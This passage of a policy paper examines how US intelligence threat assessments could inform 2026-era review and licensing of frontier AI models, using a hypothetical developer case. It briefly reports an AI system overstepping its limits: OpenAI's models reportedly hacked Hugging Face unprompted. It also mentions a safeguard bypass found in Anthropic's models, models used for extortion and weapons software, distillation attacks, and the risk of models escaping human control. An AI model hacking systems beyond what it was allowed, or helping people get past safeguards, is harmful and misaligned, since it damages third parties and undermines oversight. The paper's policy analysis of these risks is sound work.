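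The order does not name the DNI. The three agencies must coordinate with others "as appropriate", which could include ODNI, but the order does not require a threat assessment. The threshold depends on what the model can do, regardless of who might use it.

The NSA might find that a new model can write a working attack on the software that controls a city's water pumps. This would be good evidence of what the model can do, but not of whether a foreign army already has an equally good attack, whether any criminal gang wants one, or whether someone is about to steal the model. CFIUS would expect the DNI to cover such questions. Officials reviewing the model could ask them, and the NSA would know some of the answers from its own spying, but the order gives the officials no right to a written answer by a fixed date.

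The NSA is a sensible choice for judging hacking ability, because few other organizations employ as many people who can recognize a good cyberattack. But the agency also has its own interest in the result, because it breaks into foreign computer networks as well as helping to defend American ones. A model that is very good at finding software flaws could be both a danger and a useful tool. In foreign investment reviews, the DNI can tell CFIUS about such interests in a separate document. The order has no equivalent, and relies on the NSA director to keep those interests apart from the judgment of the model.

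The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens might never meet the threshold. The institute's tests under NSM-25 had also covered biological and chemical weapons.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other weaknesses. Developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Government systems holding sensitive details about the best models would also be a new target for spies. This espionage risk falls within the DNI's usual work, which is another reason to ask the director for an assessment.

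### NSPM-11

Three days after the order, Trump replaced Biden's NSM-25 with a new memorandum on the government's own use of AI for national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In its *Fact Sheet*, the White House called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military depend on single vendors. These reasons concern how the government buys and uses AI, and do not explain why the White House also dropped the old division of testing among Commerce, the NSA and the Energy Department.

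NSPM-11 requires the DNI to give priority to collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States, including chips, models, and how other governments use and regulate them. This work would be useful to a licensing office. The State Department is to share the findings with allies as appropriate.

The DNI, the NSA and the departments of Defense and Energy also had 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff and testing defenses together. One aim is to stop "malicious distillation attacks", in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers without permission.

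The memorandum allows intelligence sharing with AI companies and foreign allies, but it has no provision for sending the DNI's analysis to the officials who review a model under Executive Order 14409. A classified annex was due within 90 days and might add one. The simplest fix would be a sentence requiring the DNI to send those officials whatever the agencies know about attempts to steal or misuse the model under review.

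### Two restrictions in June

The administration restricted two companies' models before the review process was ready. On June 12, Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to the Brennan Center (2026), Fable 5 was the version open to the public, and the measure banned foreigners from using it. Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone, probably in part because a public service cannot easily check each user's nationality. The shutdown lasted 19 days (De Mooy, 2026).

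On June 26 OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities in advance, and it limited the release at their request. The government vetted the organizations that received access, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general release.

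The government published no threat assessment for either step, and the public record does not show what intelligence, if any, informed them. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, attributes the action against Fable to "security fears" but describes no evidence of a plot. The information known to have reached officials came from the developers. Anthropic had announced Mythos's hacking ability in April, and OpenAI had briefed the government before its launch.

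The measure against Anthropic was also very broad. If officials had learned that a particular foreign service was using Fable to prepare attacks, they might have had Anthropic close those accounts and watch for similar ones. A ban on all foreigners suggests that they either had no such lead or did not trust a narrower remedy. They may also have had specific intelligence and chosen the quickest legal tool. A classified threat assessment, sent later to the intelligence committees in Congress as CFIUS's are, would at least let some people outside the administration find out which explanation was true.

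### The August framework

Through July the White House negotiated with the AI companies over the framework the order required. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models, and The Information reported that the leading developers had received a draft of the framework and were commenting on it.

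On August 4, officials went through the finished framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Three people familiar with the talks told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The order makes the benchmarks secret, but not the rest of the framework. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, such as which models the framework covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments.

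Most of what the public knows comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30-day review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions. Reviewers come from various parts of the administration, and no single office is in charge.

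The last point matters most for intelligence. CFIUS receives one coordinated assessment, whereas a loose group of reviewers with no lead office might receive separate views from the NSA, the CIA and the FBI, or none at all. Officials could then cite whichever agency supported the outcome they preferred.

The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported the next day that officials were considering whether to include them. The risk of misuse makes the exemption hard to defend, because a developer can cut off a criminal who uses a closed model through its service but cannot take back weights the criminal has already copied. A reviewer should therefore care more about who might misuse an open model, and want to know before its release.

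There are two good arguments against stricter rules for open models. An American review would not reach open models from China, so stricter rules at home might only push users toward Chinese ones. Researchers and small companies also rely on open models that they can study and adapt. Because both arguments concern the harm a restriction could do, they support more lenient decisions about open models but don't justify exempting them from assessment.

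### Licensing by another name

Critics with quite different politics call the new arrangement an unofficial licensing system. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation called it a "de facto involuntary" preapproval regime and wrote that its prediction of one had come true within weeks. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes a similar case. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government forced a competitor's models off the market. The center argues that a program is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies that do not go along with it.

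The administration's answer is mostly in the order, which makes participation voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. The White House declined to comment when Axios asked about its plan to keep the framework secret. Just Security argues that the President could not have used this order to require permits anyway, because it cites no law authorizing them, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to require them without a plausible legal basis.

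The critics are right about the measure against Anthropic, which was compulsory, although it rested on export law rather than on the order. GPT-5.6 is a less clear case because OpenAI agreed to a request, and a company that sells to the government has reasons to be helpful even without a threat. Nobody outside the process knows what would happen to a developer that declined to submit a model under the August framework. The framework works very much like a license if refusal would lead to another export control order, but it is not a license if refusal would have no consequences.

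An unofficial license would be worse for a developer than an official one, because there are no published conditions the developer could claim to have met, and the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A company would also think carefully before suing an administration that was already fighting Anthropic over its blacklisting by the Pentagon.

Secrecy affects companies outside the process too. De Mooy writes that roughly 100 organizations have early access to restricted models and that nobody has published how they qualified. Early access to a model that finds software flaws lets an organization repair its own systems before attackers get the same tool. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that critics worry the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. No published rule would prevent an administration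 from giving a new model to its own party before an election and withholding it from the other, a hypothetical abuse that the Center for American Progress describes.

De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and proposes ways to do it more openly. Under export rules on encryption, the government published the key length at which controls applied but kept its assessment methods secret. The NSA could similarly publish the kinds of ability that make a model subject to review and keep the tests classified. Each review would end in one of a few defined outcomes, with written reasons. If the review period ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked some other legal power.

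That default is the reverse of the rule for Chinese drones, which led to a ban when the deadline passed. The government, which controls the pace of the review, would bear the consequences of delay. Late intelligence would also be almost useless, so the agencies would need to start work when a developer first asked whether its model was covered, much as the DNI can start on a CFIUS case before the formal filing.

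### Bills with and without an intelligence role

In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, co-sponsored it. Nolan reports that Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee AI in public view, "not buried inside the national security apparatus".

The bill would require the largest developers to hire private auditors licensed by Commerce, who would report at least every six months. It would not require a license to release a model. An auditor that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The risk would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model would have to contribute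 by helping someone make a weapon with information that is not publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, renewable if the Secretary made a new finding. No other official, including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, the administration would have had to use this procedure against Fable or argue that it was acting for another reason.

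The Secretary would have to consult only one official, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The sponsors' summary gives no role to any intelligence agency. The emergency provisions do not stop the Secretary from asking one for help, but the bill makes the answer awkward to use because the developer would be entitled at a hearing to "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no exception for classified material.

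This would protect a developer from losing to evidence it has never seen, as could happen to DJI in its case against the Pentagon. But suppose an American spy inside a foreign ministry reports that the ministry has stolen a model and plans to use it against hospitals. The Secretary would have to show the report to the developer and risk the spy's life, or build the case without it. It would be better to give the developer an unclassified summary, or to show the report only to a lawyer for the developer who has a security clearance, and the bill could provide for both.

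Reporting to Congress is another weak point. The Secretary could attach a classified annex to the notice of an emergency order, so the drafters evidently expected some of the evidence to be secret. But the notice would go to the commerce and judiciary committees, not to the intelligence committees, which receive the DNI's CFIUS analyses and are used to judging such material.

| Scheme | Who decides | Intelligence agencies' part | What the developer learns |
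|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Senate bill | Commerce office | NSA coordinates and lends staff | An explanation of any ban |
| NSM-25 (2024–2026) | The developer | NSA tests; ODNI studies foreign threats to AI companies | Test findings and recommendations |
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA director designates; developer takes part voluntarily | NSA helps run the process; DNI not named | Assessments, "as appropriate" |
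| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce, in emergencies | None specified | Everything the Secretary relied on |

Trahan's concern about secrecy is reasonable given how the August framework came about, but a civilian agency can lead the decisions and still get secret analysis, as the Treasury does at CFIUS. The FRONTIER Act could require the DNI to provide similar analysis without giving an intelligence agency any control over the outcome.

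Commerce would need the help more than most departments because it has no member of the intelligence community, whereas the Treasury, State, Energy, Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments each have at least one. Two other measures before Congress would bring Commerce closer to the intelligence agencies. One is a section of an intelligence authorization bill on an intelligence community counterintelligence office at Commerce. Counterintelligence normally means protection against foreign spies, so the office might be better at guarding the developers' secrets held by the department than at assessing who would misuse a model.

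The other measure, S. 3288, would give the DNI 60 days to write a strategy for coordinating and sharing foreign intelligence on critical and emerging technologies. *Require the Director of National Intelligence to develop a strategy*, on the legislative site Congress.wiki, warns that the short deadline could produce a rushed plan, and that wider sharing with civilian agencies could threaten Americans' privacy unless the law sets limits. Privacy is a serious concern for AI because many of the people who use and misuse American models are Americans. Still, a general strategy would help by giving Commerce a regular source of intelligence before anyone had to decide how to use it in a particular case.

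### The DNI as chair

The Washington Examiner reported that on October 4, 2026, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The task force has 120 days to report, until about the beginning of February 2027.

The appointment gives the DNI a leading part in AI policy four months after an executive order that did not name the director. It should help the intelligence agencies' knowledge reach the people who write the rules. A chair who can direct what the agencies collect is well placed to notice, for example, that nobody is sending the reviewers of new models information about attempts to steal those models.

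The task force also gives Clayton the kind of policy role that Congress kept from the DNI at CFIUS in 2007. If it recommends strict controls on AI models, Clayton's analysts may later have to assess threats that would justify those controls, knowing what their director has already said in public. They would then be under pressure to overstate the threats, or to understate them if the recommendation had been softer. The task force could reduce this pressure by having career analysts write its account of the threat as a separate document, finished before the members discuss what to do about it.

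## 2025 and 2026: what intelligence can say about a model, and who holds it

The DNI could help officials license AI models only if the intelligence agencies know something useful about who might misuse the models. Most of the detailed public evidence on this from 2025 and 2026 comes from AI developers, because they can see what people do with their models. The agencies may know much more than they publish, especially about people who have not yet tried to use a model.

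### Dividing up the risk of a release

Larkfield, a hypothetical small developer in Colorado, wants to release a model called Tarn, which is very good at finding flaws in hospital software and solving problems in laboratory work. The intelligence agencies might know that a foreign spy service has approached two of Larkfield's engineers. They might also know that a criminal gang has bought access to several hospital networks but has hardly any programmers, and that a militant group has rented a laboratory but can't grow anything in it.

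The agencies could report all this without using Tarn. But testers would have to find out whether Tarn can write a working attack on hospital software, how much it helps a beginner in a laboratory, and whether its safeguards still work when a user splits a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces.

| Question about Tarn | Part of the risk | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants its abilities, and what for? | Threat | Intelligence agencies; the developer, once people use its models |
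| Who is trying to steal its weights? | Threat | Intelligence agencies and the developer's security staff |
| Which groups lack only a skill that it has? | Threat | Intelligence agencies and testers together |
| Do its safeguards and security hold? | Vulnerability | Testers and the developer |
| What damage would an attack do? | Consequence | Hospitals and health officials |
| Could attackers get the same help elsewhere? | Consequence | Testers of rival models |

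As with an investment, only the added danger counts. Releasing Tarn would add little danger if the gang could already download an equally good model from China.

### What developers have found

A developer can examine suspicious activity on its own service and ban the accounts responsible. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand ransoms, sometimes of more than $500,000. The operation may have affected at least 17 organizations in one month. Claude helped break into networks, selected which data to take, and analyzed the victims' finances to estimate how much they could pay. The report does not identify the criminal or a country, or explain how Anthropic first noticed the operation.

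Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket and two missile programs, using Claude in place of human software engineers. Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons work. Within hours of test-firing a rocket, the group's members asked Claude why the test had failed. Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally uncovered such programs by examining recovered hardware and public sources, but a developer may now learn of a failed test on the same day from the engineers' questions to its model.

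Attribution is often harder. The same report describes a Russian-speaking hacker who targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI agents that rebuilt malware whenever security software detected it. Anthropic found its evidence consistent with public reporting that ties the hacker to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. Crude attacks used to suggest amateurs, but skill has become an unreliable clue now that AI can supply it. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that technical skill no longer separated low-risk users from high-risk ones. An intelligence analyst who judged a group by its programmers' skill might therefore underestimate the threat it poses.

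OpenAI's recent cases mostly concern propaganda. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a Russian operation built around a supposed think tank in Israel. The operation seems to have reached few people. In October OpenAI banned accounts behind another Russian operation, which ran a fake research center in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the center's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI could read the reports, but only an intelligence agency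 could probably find out who received them.

Developers also see attempts to copy their models. In a report on late 2025, Google's threat researchers said companies and academic researchers were frequently trying to extract its models' abilities from their answers. Google's team had not seen the most skilled hacking groups, which usually work for governments, attack frontier models directly, according to iAfrica. By September 2026 Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs of copying its models this way. Operators linked to Alibaba peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. A spy service that wanted the weights might start by bribing an employee, and an intelligence agency would have a better chance than the developer of noticing that.

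This evidence has limits. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable ones rather than typical misuse, and the Chinese labs it accuses of copying are its competitors. It does admit embarrassing failures, such as helping Iranian security agencies build surveillance tools, which makes the reports more credible. A developer also can't see what people do once they stop using its model. Anthropic banned the group in Yemen, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. It also banned a consultant who used Claude to design a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models.

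Apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Officials reviewing a new model before its release would likewise have records of misuse only for older, weaker models.

### What the government has published

Each year the DNI publishes an unclassified assessment of threats to the United States. The 2026 edition, published in March, gave AI much more space than the previous two. It treats AI mainly as worsening threats from states and terrorists, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Gabbard (2026), then the DNI, presented the assessment to the Senate and called China "the most capable competitor" in AI. She added that AI could help design weapons and had already influenced the choice of targets in recent wars. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual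 Threat Assessment*, reads the document as a shift toward treating technology as a contest between states.

That is useful background for a licensing official but would not help much with Tarn. Gabbard's written testimony gives only one example of criminals or spies misusing an AI tool, a data-extortion operation in August 2025. She listed the victims as government, healthcare, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic's report that month listed the same kinds of victim in the same order, so her example probably came from a developer.

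Defense One reports that Gabbard said China ran this operation. Neither her written testimony nor Anthropic's report attributes it to China. The report's reconstruction of the criminal's instructions to Claude includes a request to communicate in Russian. A Russian speaker could work for anyone, but the public evidence that China ran the operation is weak.

Defense One also found no meaningful mention in the public assessment of election interference or disinformation, which intelligence officials had discussed at length in 2024. OpenAI's cases later that year involved both Russia and Iran. The omission may reflect a judgment that such campaigns do little harm, or the administration's dislike of efforts to police misinformation. An official who relied only on the public assessment would have missed a kind of misuse that developers were finding.

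By June the warnings were more urgent. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told business leaders to prepare for AI-powered attacks within months, not years.

The most detailed official account of Chinese models came from Congress. On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation, which drew on classified briefings and documents from American companies that use Chinese models. Their most alarming public finding was that an open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US export restrictions, could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too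 dangerous for general release five months earlier.

This finding also came from an American AI developer, although a federal standards agency separately judged Zhipu's model the best open model at hacking so far. The finding would matter a great deal to a decision about Tarn, because criminals who could not get Tarn could download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Zhipu could not see what they did with it on their own computers, so police and intelligence agencies might be the only ones able to find out. The committees cite public reports that someone who broke into several South Korean banks this fall used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

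### What the secret evidence might add

The public record may make the intelligence agencies look less informed than they are. Developers publish their most striking cases and agencies keep theirs secret, so developers would seem to know more about misuse even if the opposite were true. Gabbard may have picked the extortion case because it was already public and citing it would not expose a source. Freshfields called the 2025 annual assessment "merely the unclassified tip of the intelligence iceberg". The House report has a public annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force and also a classified annex, and only people with clearances know whether the classified one contains evidence of a planned attack.

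This is a good argument, particularly about intent. An intercepted message could reveal that a group wants a pathogen months before any member opens an account with an AI company. Outsiders cannot weigh such evidence, but they should not assume it doesn't exist.

They should not assume that it does, either. In the TikTok case, the government had secret evidence but no specific intelligence of Chinese manipulation in the United States. The agencies could have extensive files on Chinese laboratories and almost nothing on criminal gangs. A list of gaps, like those in the DNI's full analyses for CFIUS, would at least show officials with clearances which subjects the files barely cover. Even excellent secret files can't replace a test of whether Tarn's safeguards work.

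### A trial with 153 beginners

A model that does well in tests may still be little help to a real person. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. The participants had eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off.

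Models of that generation had outperformed experts on written biology tests. In the laboratory, four of the 77 people who could use models completed the three central tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 who could not (6.6 percent). The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

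The models may still have helped people in the trial. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish, but so few did that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that people with a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed, with a plausible range from about 0.75 to 2.6 times. People with models also tended to get further before they failed.

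The gain was much clearer for work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that beginners with models were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet.

Which result is more relevant to the militants in the rented laboratory depends on their skills. If none of them has ever grown cells, the Boston trial is the closer comparison. If they have recruited a technician who is skilled at lab work but can't plan an experiment, Zhang's result is more worrying. They would have to find their own equipment and materials, which the trial supplied, but they could take years and hire help. Intelligence agencies might know about the militants' skills and resources, which no test of the model would reveal. The group in Yemen shows how much this information can matter, because it already had the hardware and the expertise to use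 it, and Claude could fill the gap in software.

Both studies are also going out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their trial as a worst-case estimate. According to WDBO, Anthropic said its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. But officials would be licensing much stronger models.

### Weaknesses in the internet's encryption

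Developers can also be the first to know about a danger to everybody. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two new attacks on cryptographic algorithms that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview. Anthropic could publish the attacks because they affected no system in use.

The next discoveries were more serious. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the public and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods, and they saw no immediate threat to the public.

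The government had issued its own warnings three days earlier, without naming the companies. An NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On the same day, the NSA and two other bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how bad the situation was.

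Both statements could be true if the weaknesses are grave but hard to exploit soon. The public had to guess whether this was the case. An explanation of the uncertainty, of the kind ODNI's analytic standards require, would have helped.

The companies knew what their models had found, but they could not easily tell whether a foreign government had found it too. They acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs". Intelligence agencies are better suited to assess whether a rival has the same attack and whether it has stored the messages it would want to decrypt.

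The government depended on the companies to report their discoveries voluntarily. The companies say they did so promptly, but they are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so the public can't check. A license for releasing models would not have solved this problem, because the danger arose during testing, before either model was public.

### Sharing in both directions

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that the government should share its intelligence on who might steal a model, and that AI companies should share their records of attacks and misuse. CSET accepts that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it could reveal a source.

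The documented cases support sharing in both directions. Anthropic's 2025 report describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies. The company found many of their accounts through public reporting and more through private exchanges of threat intelligence. In the Yemen case, Anthropic shared information with government and private partners. It knew what the rocket engineers were stuck on, which an intelligence agency might not have known even if it had identified them.

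Such exchanges help much less when no outsider meant any harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. An intelligence agency had no spy or criminal to investigate, and much of the evidence would have been in OpenAI's own records.

Gabbard mentioned this kind of danger in one sentence of her testimony, warning of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people", but she offered no evidence about any particular model. Intelligence agencies might learn of a similar accident at a foreign laboratory, or of an adversary trying to cause one.

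## How a threat assessment could inform an AI license

Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law before any office could license frontier models. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) reached that view after surveying the powers the government already had, and considered CFIUS unlikely to license models directly. A president could require threat assessments without a new law. President Trump created the DNI's duty to assess threats in telecommunications reviews by executive order, and a similar order could cover the voluntary model reviews under Executive Order 14409. Officials could then learn whether the assessments were useful before any licensing began.

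Suppose Congress created a license and gave the decision to a civilian office in the Commerce Department, with the DNI as a nonvoting adviser. The office would still have to decide what to ask the DNI and how often.

### Three designs

An application to release an AI model names a developer instead of a foreign buyer, and the developer is usually not the danger. If Larkfield, a hypothetical Colorado developer, applied to release a model called Tarn, the licensing office would learn more by asking who would gain most from Tarn's abilities than by asking what threat Larkfield poses. Much of the answer would also apply to the next company's model. For example, a gang that has access to hospital networks but no programmers could use any model that can write the code for an attack.

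Under one design, the DNI would still write a full assessment of every model. Analysts would then look for facts about the particular developer, such as a foreign spy service approaching its engineers. But they would spend most of their time rewriting the same account of gangs and governments.

Another design relies on a standing assessment of everyone known to want dangerous help from AI, with a page or two of updates for each application. This is cheaper, and the assessment is ready when officials need to act quickly. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a hurried decision in June 2026. Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. About a day later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the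 models. Anthropic said the department's letter gave no specific details of the concern.

Nobody could have written a full threat assessment in a day, but with a standing assessment, officials could have checked whether any known group was trying to get past safeguards of this kind. Amazon's finding was evidence of a vulnerability but did not show that anyone was about to exploit it. Rasser, who wants Congress to create a permanent review agency, objects that the government took one technology company's word over another's.

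The mixed design uses the standing assessment with a short update for most models and a full assessment for a few. It seems the best of the three designs because it saves work and can still catch threats specific to a single case. Its weakness is that someone has to choose which models get a full assessment before anyone has examined them closely.

### Rules for the mixed design

| Part | Possible rule |
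|---|---|
| Trigger for a full assessment | Testers find a dangerous ability that no available model has, an agency reports an attempt to steal from the developer, or the developer plans to let anyone download the weights |
| Contents | Which groups want the model's abilities, which skills they lack, and who is trying to steal the weights |
| Gaps | On the first page: what the agencies looked for and could not find, what they hardly looked for, and what lies outside their work |
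| Confidence | A numerical range for each judgment, and how good the evidence behind it is |
| Deadline | Day 20 of a 30-day review |
| Recipient | The licensing office; Congress's intelligence committees after the decision |
| Unclassified summary | To the developer by day 22 |
| If the DNI is late | The office decides from the standing assessment, and the DNI explains the delay to the intelligence committees |
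| Updates | The standing assessment every six months, and an early update after a theft or a serious attack that used AI |

The rule for late assessments follows the one for nuclear plants. It avoids both an automatic refusal, as in the drone law, and a release with no threat information. It works badly if the standing assessment is out of date, so some events must trigger an early update.

Analysts might think an attack is likely but have little confidence in that judgment because it depends on one informant they have never tested. A licensing official who knows their confidence is low could choose conditions that are easy to lift, since a single new report might overturn the judgment.

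An AI license would differ most from CFIUS in how officials could use new intelligence after release. Once the committee has cleared a deal, the CFIUS law lets it reopen the case only if a company gave false or incomplete information or seriously broke the terms it had agreed to. New intelligence about the buyer is not enough. This rule gives investors certainty, and unwinding a merger is expensive. But a developer can restrict a model on its own servers in an afternoon, and the people who want to misuse it may change from month to month, so a license should allow officials to act on new intelligence. They would have to explain each decision, or the license would be worth little to the developer. Nobody can recall an open model after release, so its first assessment has to be especially careful.

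### Tarn in thirty days

Three weeks before applying, Larkfield asks the licensing office whether Tarn needs a license. The office alerts the DNI, whose analysts start the threat assessment early, as they can in CFIUS reviews.

On day 0 the office accepts the application. On day 3 government testers report that Tarn finds flaws in hospital software that no available model can find, which triggers a full assessment. The standing assessment already covers the gang and the militants with the rented laboratory, so the analysts ask the other agencies only for new information and for anything about Larkfield. On day 8 the FBI reports the approach to Larkfield's engineers.

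On day 10 the office sends Larkfield the government's description of how the company protects Tarn's weights. The description doesn't mention the spy service. Larkfield replies that it is out of date because the company moved the weights in March to a system that only six people can access. The analysts correct the draft and send it on day 14 to the agencies that contributed. The NSA thinks the draft underrates the gang, and the analysts record its dissent.

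The DNI delivers the assessment on day 20, estimating about a 10 percent chance that the gang will try to use Tarn within a year. The evidence is poor because no agency has a source inside the gang. The first page also lists two subjects on which the agencies have nothing to offer: Americans acting alone, and harmful behavior by Tarn itself. Larkfield receives a two-page unclassified summary on day 22.

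On day 24 an agency intercepts a message in which the gang's leader offers money to anyone who can get hold of a model that is good with hospital software. The next day the DNI sends a supplement that raises the estimate to 40 percent. The office tells Larkfield that it is considering conditions because criminals may be seeking a model like Tarn, but does not say how it knows. Larkfield offers to check the identity of every customer who wants to test hospital software. On day 29 the office grants a license on that condition.

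The ten days between the assessment and the deadline, the same number CFIUS had under the 2007 act, may be too few. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a Washington think tank's set of comments edited by Rosen and O'Brien, the researcher Theo Bearman points out that outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time AI companies give them. If the intercept had arrived on day 29, the office could have granted the license and set a date to review it.

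### When intelligence changes the decision

Some invented numbers show why the supplement mattered. Suppose a successful attack on hospitals would do $500 million of damage, and Tarn would raise the gang's chance of success by 20 percentage points. The identity checks would prevent 80 percent of the expected loss but cost $15 million, mainly because hospitals would wait longer for help fixing their software.

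If there is a 10 percent chance that the gang tries, releasing Tarn without conditions carries an expected loss of $10 million (0.10 × 0.20 × $500 million). The checks would cost $15 million and leave $2 million of expected loss, a total of $17 million, so they are not worth it. If the chance is 40 percent, the expected loss without conditions rises to $40 million, and the checks are worth their cost.

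| Illustrative case | Chance the gang tries | Chance of success that Tarn adds | Expected cost, no conditions | Expected cost, with checks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intercept | 10% | 20 points | $10 million | $17 million | Release |
| After the intercept | 40% | 20 points | $40 million | $23 million | Release with checks |
| After the intercept, with an equally good open model nearly ready for download | 40% | 2 points | $4 million | $15.8 million | Release |

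The checks become worth their cost when the chance of an attack reaches about 19 percent. An intercept that raised the estimate from 10 percent to 15 would not have changed the decision. In the last case, the checks would not be justified even if the gang were certain to attack, because Tarn would add so little to what the gang could get elsewhere. If the checks cost only $1 million, the office should have required them before the intercept. If refusing the license would cost hospitals and other users $60 million, the office should not refuse it because of this gang, even if the analysts were certain it would attack.

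The DNI supplies only one of the numbers in the table. Intelligence about intent matters most when a model adds a real danger and the remedy is burdensome enough to make officials hesitate.

The wording of the assessment matters too. In ODNI's table of probability terms, 40 percent counts as "unlikely", so an assessment could use that word correctly, but an official who read it without the number might well release Tarn with no checks.

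This calculation fails for the worst dangers. If an attack with a pathogen could do $500 billion of damage and the other numbers stayed the same, a chance of about 1 in 5,000 would justify the cost of the checks. Intelligence analysts can't distinguish 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 500, and the lowest term in ODNI's table begins at 1 percent. The office would want strict conditions for a model that posed such a danger, whatever the DNI reported. Intelligence would be more useful for designing those conditions, for instance by showing which missing skill keeps most groups from carrying out an attack.

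### Workload

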